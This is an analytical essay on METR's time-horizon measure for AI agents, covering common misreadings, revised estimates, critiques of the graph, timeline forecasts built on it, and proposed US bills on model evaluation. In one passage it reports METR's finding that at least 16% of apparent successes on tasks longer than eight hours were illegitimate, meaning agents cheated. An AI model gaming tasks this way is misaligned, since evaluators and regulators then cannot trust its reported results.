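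Later summaries left out more detail. One website's AI-generated summary of the MIT Technology Review article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026) rounds the interval to between two and 20 hours, gives no success rate for the five-hour figure, and wrongly calls METR an MIT research group.

Reference pages keep repeating such figures, and their short descriptions are often less accurate than their notes on method. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the measure as the longest task a model can complete, then correctly explains how METR fits a curve to successes and failures. The longest completed task is a different statistic, because a model with a five-hour horizon fails some one-hour tasks and completes some ten-hour ones. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, correctly labels a chart with the 50% success rate but summarises it as showing the work that AI can complete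 "reliably". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* defines the measure as how long an AI can work before it needs human help, a definition METR explicitly rejects.

Writers who try to correct misreadings of a result can still omit its conditions. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, opens by reporting that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours. The sentence omits that this estimate is for a 50% success rate, and METR had lowered the estimate to about 12 hours two weeks before the article appeared.

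METR also revised its figures for Opus 4.5. The January estimate below comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last row comes from METR's data file as Metavert read it in October.

| Estimate for Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 27 min |
| January 2026, larger suite | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | — |
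| October 2026, larger suite, corrected | about 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h | about 49 min |

"Nearly five hours" is still right, though the upper limit has halved. The 80% horizon has nearly doubled, partly because METR's modelling error had made it too short, so the 27-minute figure that some still quote as proof that reliability has stalled is out of date.

### Working time, delegation and an accurate headline

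Thomas Kwa's note for METR lists the most common misreadings of the time horizon, starting with the belief that it is how long an AI can work alone. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans. Measuring how long agents run without supervision requires usage logs.

An agent can fail at tasks shorter than its horizon, so it is also a misreading to assume that people can hand over any such task. On METR's curve, using the December figures, Opus 4.5 has about a 72% chance of completing a one-hour task. A manager who delegated ten such tasks should expect about three failures, and might have to check all ten to find them.

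Kwa says some work has to be reliable and is hard to check, so it is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The same curve gives a 98% success rate for tasks of about 20 seconds, but METR can't test this. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR's whole suite contains.

A task's length is also only a rough guide to whether an agent can do it. According to a commenter on LessWrong, Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, and about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. Many of the shorter tasks were in computer security, where the model did worse. The differences are much larger outside software. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

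Doubling the horizon also does not halve the human work, because even if an agent needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. METR adds that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job.

The Decoder's headline would be more accurate as "Claude Opus 4.5 completes about half of METR's software tasks that take people five hours, evaluator estimates." The first sentence could then add that the five-hour figure might be as low as two hours or as high as 20, and that it falls to 27 minutes at an 80% success rate.

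### Whether the graph can support policy claims

A legislator who wants to know whether AI is improving quickly doesn't need an exact horizon for any one model. The best evidence for METR's graph is how later models compared with its trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, the best model would have reached about four hours by April 2026. That month, METR estimated a horizon of 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, but even the bottom of the interval is about twice the projection.

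METR also compared other curves and found that, for models released up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

A reader who replied to Nathan Witkin's critique of the graph argued that critics should predict where the trend will fail. The reader recalled that some had expected it not to hold outside software, but METR later found similar growth in other fields. That result is much stronger evidence about the pace of progress than about what AI can do in a given job.

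Kwa thinks the graph is useful but that people read too much into it. He stands by the long-run doubling time and the projection of a month-long horizon around 2030, but says he has no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Thompson reports that Kwa's colleague Sydney Von Arx also said people read too much into the graph. Thompson himself expects AI to be more disruptive than sceptics believe, but to affect the economy less than most enthusiasts predict.

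The choice of success rate can change which model looks better. In the figures that Metavert collected, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has one of about 6.4 hours. At 80%, Gemini is ahead, with 90 minutes to Opus's 70. The intervals for the 80% figures overlap so much that this order could easily be wrong, but readers who saw only a headline about the 12-hour figure would not know that the ranking is in question.

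Witkin goes further and argues that the graph supports no meaningful conclusion. People cite it to argue that AI may soon replace much of the workforce or threaten humanity, and he thinks it provides almost no evidence for either claim. Besides objecting to the human times, he points out that a single mistake rarely causes failure on METR's tasks, and that the tasks never require agents to compete or cooperate. An agent could have a long horizon on such tasks and still be useless for work in which one error ruins the result.

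Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to the graph's vertical axis, which is the time tasks take humans. They note that counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer, so human time doesn't measure one kind of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus and Davis, 2025), they argue that GPT-4's horizon, which was about four minutes, could have been 30 seconds or 20 minutes with other reasonable collections of counting and question-answering tasks. They praise METR's tasks and most of its technical report, but say that its blog and social media posts left out the report's careful qualifications.

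A 40-fold range is plausible across different kinds of work, because METR's horizons for visual computer use are far below those for software. Within METR's own suite, the choice of tasks creates much less uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Marcus and Davis's argument is therefore strong against treating a software horizon as a measure of AI in general, but weaker against the claim that AI has improved rapidly at software.

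Marcus wrote again in May 2026, when the estimate for Mythos Preview caused alarm online. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes three main points:

- A 50% success rate is a low bar, and most work demands much more.
- Much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as programs that run and check code, so it does not prove that larger models will keep improving.
- Growth need not continue. A baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling it until college.

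Using a 50% success threshold makes the time horizons look more impressive, but it doesn't account for their growth. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon rose from about 49 minutes to 3.1 hours, a factor of 3.8, while the 50% horizon rose by a factor of 3.6. Marcus's point about tools matters to investors who want to know whether larger models will pay off, but less to a regulator worried about what a complete agent can do, because the tools are part of the agent.

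Marcus is right that past growth can't guarantee future growth, but his baby comparison does not help predict when the growth will stop. He also made a testable prediction that Mythos would complete less than 20% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work.

The graph is good evidence for a law that assumes rapid progress in software, such as one that requires regulators to update their tests every few months. It would be a poor basis for a legal threshold. If a law had applied to models with horizons above four hours, regulators could not have told in December 2025 whether it covered Opus 4.5, because the interval for its horizon ran from under two hours to over 20.

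### From time horizons to forecast dates

Many forecasts start from METR's trend and add their own assumptions. The best known is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

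One of the model's two methods extends METR's trend to the horizon that the forecasters think a superhuman coder would need. METR's results help set the starting point and the recent doubling time. The forecasters have to judge how long the required horizon is, how much AI will speed up its own development, and whether each doubling will take less time than the one before.

The last assumption matters enormously. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, *n* doublings take

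*T*(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*) months.

Suppose the horizon starts at five hours and the first doubling takes seven months. Ten doublings would bring it to about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. These would take 70 months at a constant pace, or about 46 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the last (*r* = 0.9). In the second case, even an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than 70 months.

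An AI with an infinite horizon could do any task people can do, however long. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project argues that an AI much more capable than people would have an infinite horizon by definition, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. It originally gave this kind of growth a 45% weight and now thinks the weight should have been higher. Kwa agrees that the argument is good but says there is little data on how fast the growth would be. He notes that changing this one assumption in the group's forecasting model can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

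The group paid $500 each to two critics who found mistakes in the original model, Peter Johnson and a physicist who writes online as titotal. Titotal found a bug in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research, and fixing it moved the median date back by nine months. Together, the corrections and improvements moved one author's median for the trend-extension method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

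Errors in the forecasters' model can therefore move a forecast by more than two years. Someone who wrote that "METR's data point to superhuman coders in 2027" would have credited METR with a date that depended heavily on other people's assumptions and on a bug in the model.

Titotal argues that nobody should base major decisions on models without a strong theoretical basis or a good record against past data, and that many different curves fit the history of time horizons. The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit, but replies that people have to make decisions that depend on the date anyway, and that a model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. It also points out that publishing the model allowed critics to find the bugs. This is a good reason to publish such a model, but readers should still treat the median as one author's estimate and check how far it moves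 when the assumptions change.

A short summary can make forecasting a date from a growth rate look simpler than it is. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post about the January update, says that horizons had begun to grow tenfold each year, up from about threefold before 2024. It takes this as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could be about three years away. Three years of tenfold growth would turn a five-hour horizon into 5,000 hours, while three years at METR's older rate of 3.3 times a year would give about 180 hours, or roughly a month of work. The post also expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

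The definition of the horizon can matter more than its growth. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon by comparing a model's reliability with that of people on the same tasks, which gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 845,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, that figure would drop to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI matches people would move only from early to late 2026. A forecaster might reasonably use this method to estimate that date, but a journalist who quoted either horizon by itself would badly mislead readers.

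Recent forecasts have more often been too low than too high. Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case the faster recent pace continued. Opus 4.6 reached half of her figure the month after she made this prediction.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He expected a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath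 by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

Todd's results are a good reason not to assume that a forecast of fast progress must be hype. They do not confirm the predicted date of a superhuman coder, because a forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores and still predict too early a date for a company to automate all of its programming. The correction to the *AI 2027* model fixed mistakes in the calculation, so it does not show that progress was slow.

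### Time horizons in official work and US bills

The UK government's AI Security Institute also uses time horizons, and it reports the token budget alongside the 80% horizons for its hacking tasks. An official who quoted one of those horizons without its budget could make the same models look seven times more or less capable.

According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives the best public models in early 2026 a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models had probably reached at least 16 hours and three to four hours respectively. It also found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. A lawmaker who saw only the 12-hour figure would not know that the horizon is much shorter at 80% success, that some apparent successes involved cheating, or that companies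 probably had stronger models they had not released.

Members of Congress now want to use evaluations to decide whether companies may release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

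| Proposal | Who would test | What would depend on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Whether a model meets government safety standards before internal use or release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could block dangerous models |

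The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. The version introduced in July would have required model cards (summaries of a model's abilities and limits), independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also aimed to replace differing state rules with national ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far, but said it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. That objection does not apply to the three current proposals, since none of them overrides stronger state laws.

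Supporters of independent verifiers argue that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. In a press release for the FRONTIER Act, published on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could encourage better methods, but it could also reward lenient verifiers if developers choose and pay them. The regulator would therefore have to check the verifiers' work. Government evaluators would avoid that conflict of interest, but the government would have to hire enough specialists to test models inside several companies at once.

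There may not be enough evaluators for either approach. METR warns that people shouldn't treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, because its capacity is limited. The White House is already adding to the demand for evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

A more basic objection is that lawmakers may require tests that nobody knows how to run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this objection in June to a federal framework proposed by OpenAI. The framework's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist, and the framework does not specify what has to come first. The newer bills could have the same problem, since even METR could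 not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Congress could fund the development of these methods and set minimum standards for them before making a model's release depend on the results.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. In 18 months, AI agents' time horizons would grow about sevenfold at the long-run pace METR has measured, and about 18-fold at the pace since 2023. A test suite built when the bill passed might be too easy for agents by the time the rules applied.

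The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, CAISI would need a measure that doesn't depend on small choices by the evaluator. Suppose a company had agreed that no new model would more than double the time horizon of the last. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, would have broken the limit, since Opus 4.5's was about 4.9 hours. But if CAISI counted only METR's private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would fall to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models, removing the public tasks changes the horizon by no more than about 10%. If that was true of Opus 4.5, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would have been 1.3 to 1.6 times as long, which is within the limit.

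The bill would also allow limits on what goes into developing a model. A cap on computing power would be easier to check than a cap on capability, but it would not stop a company from getting more capability out of the same amount of computing power.
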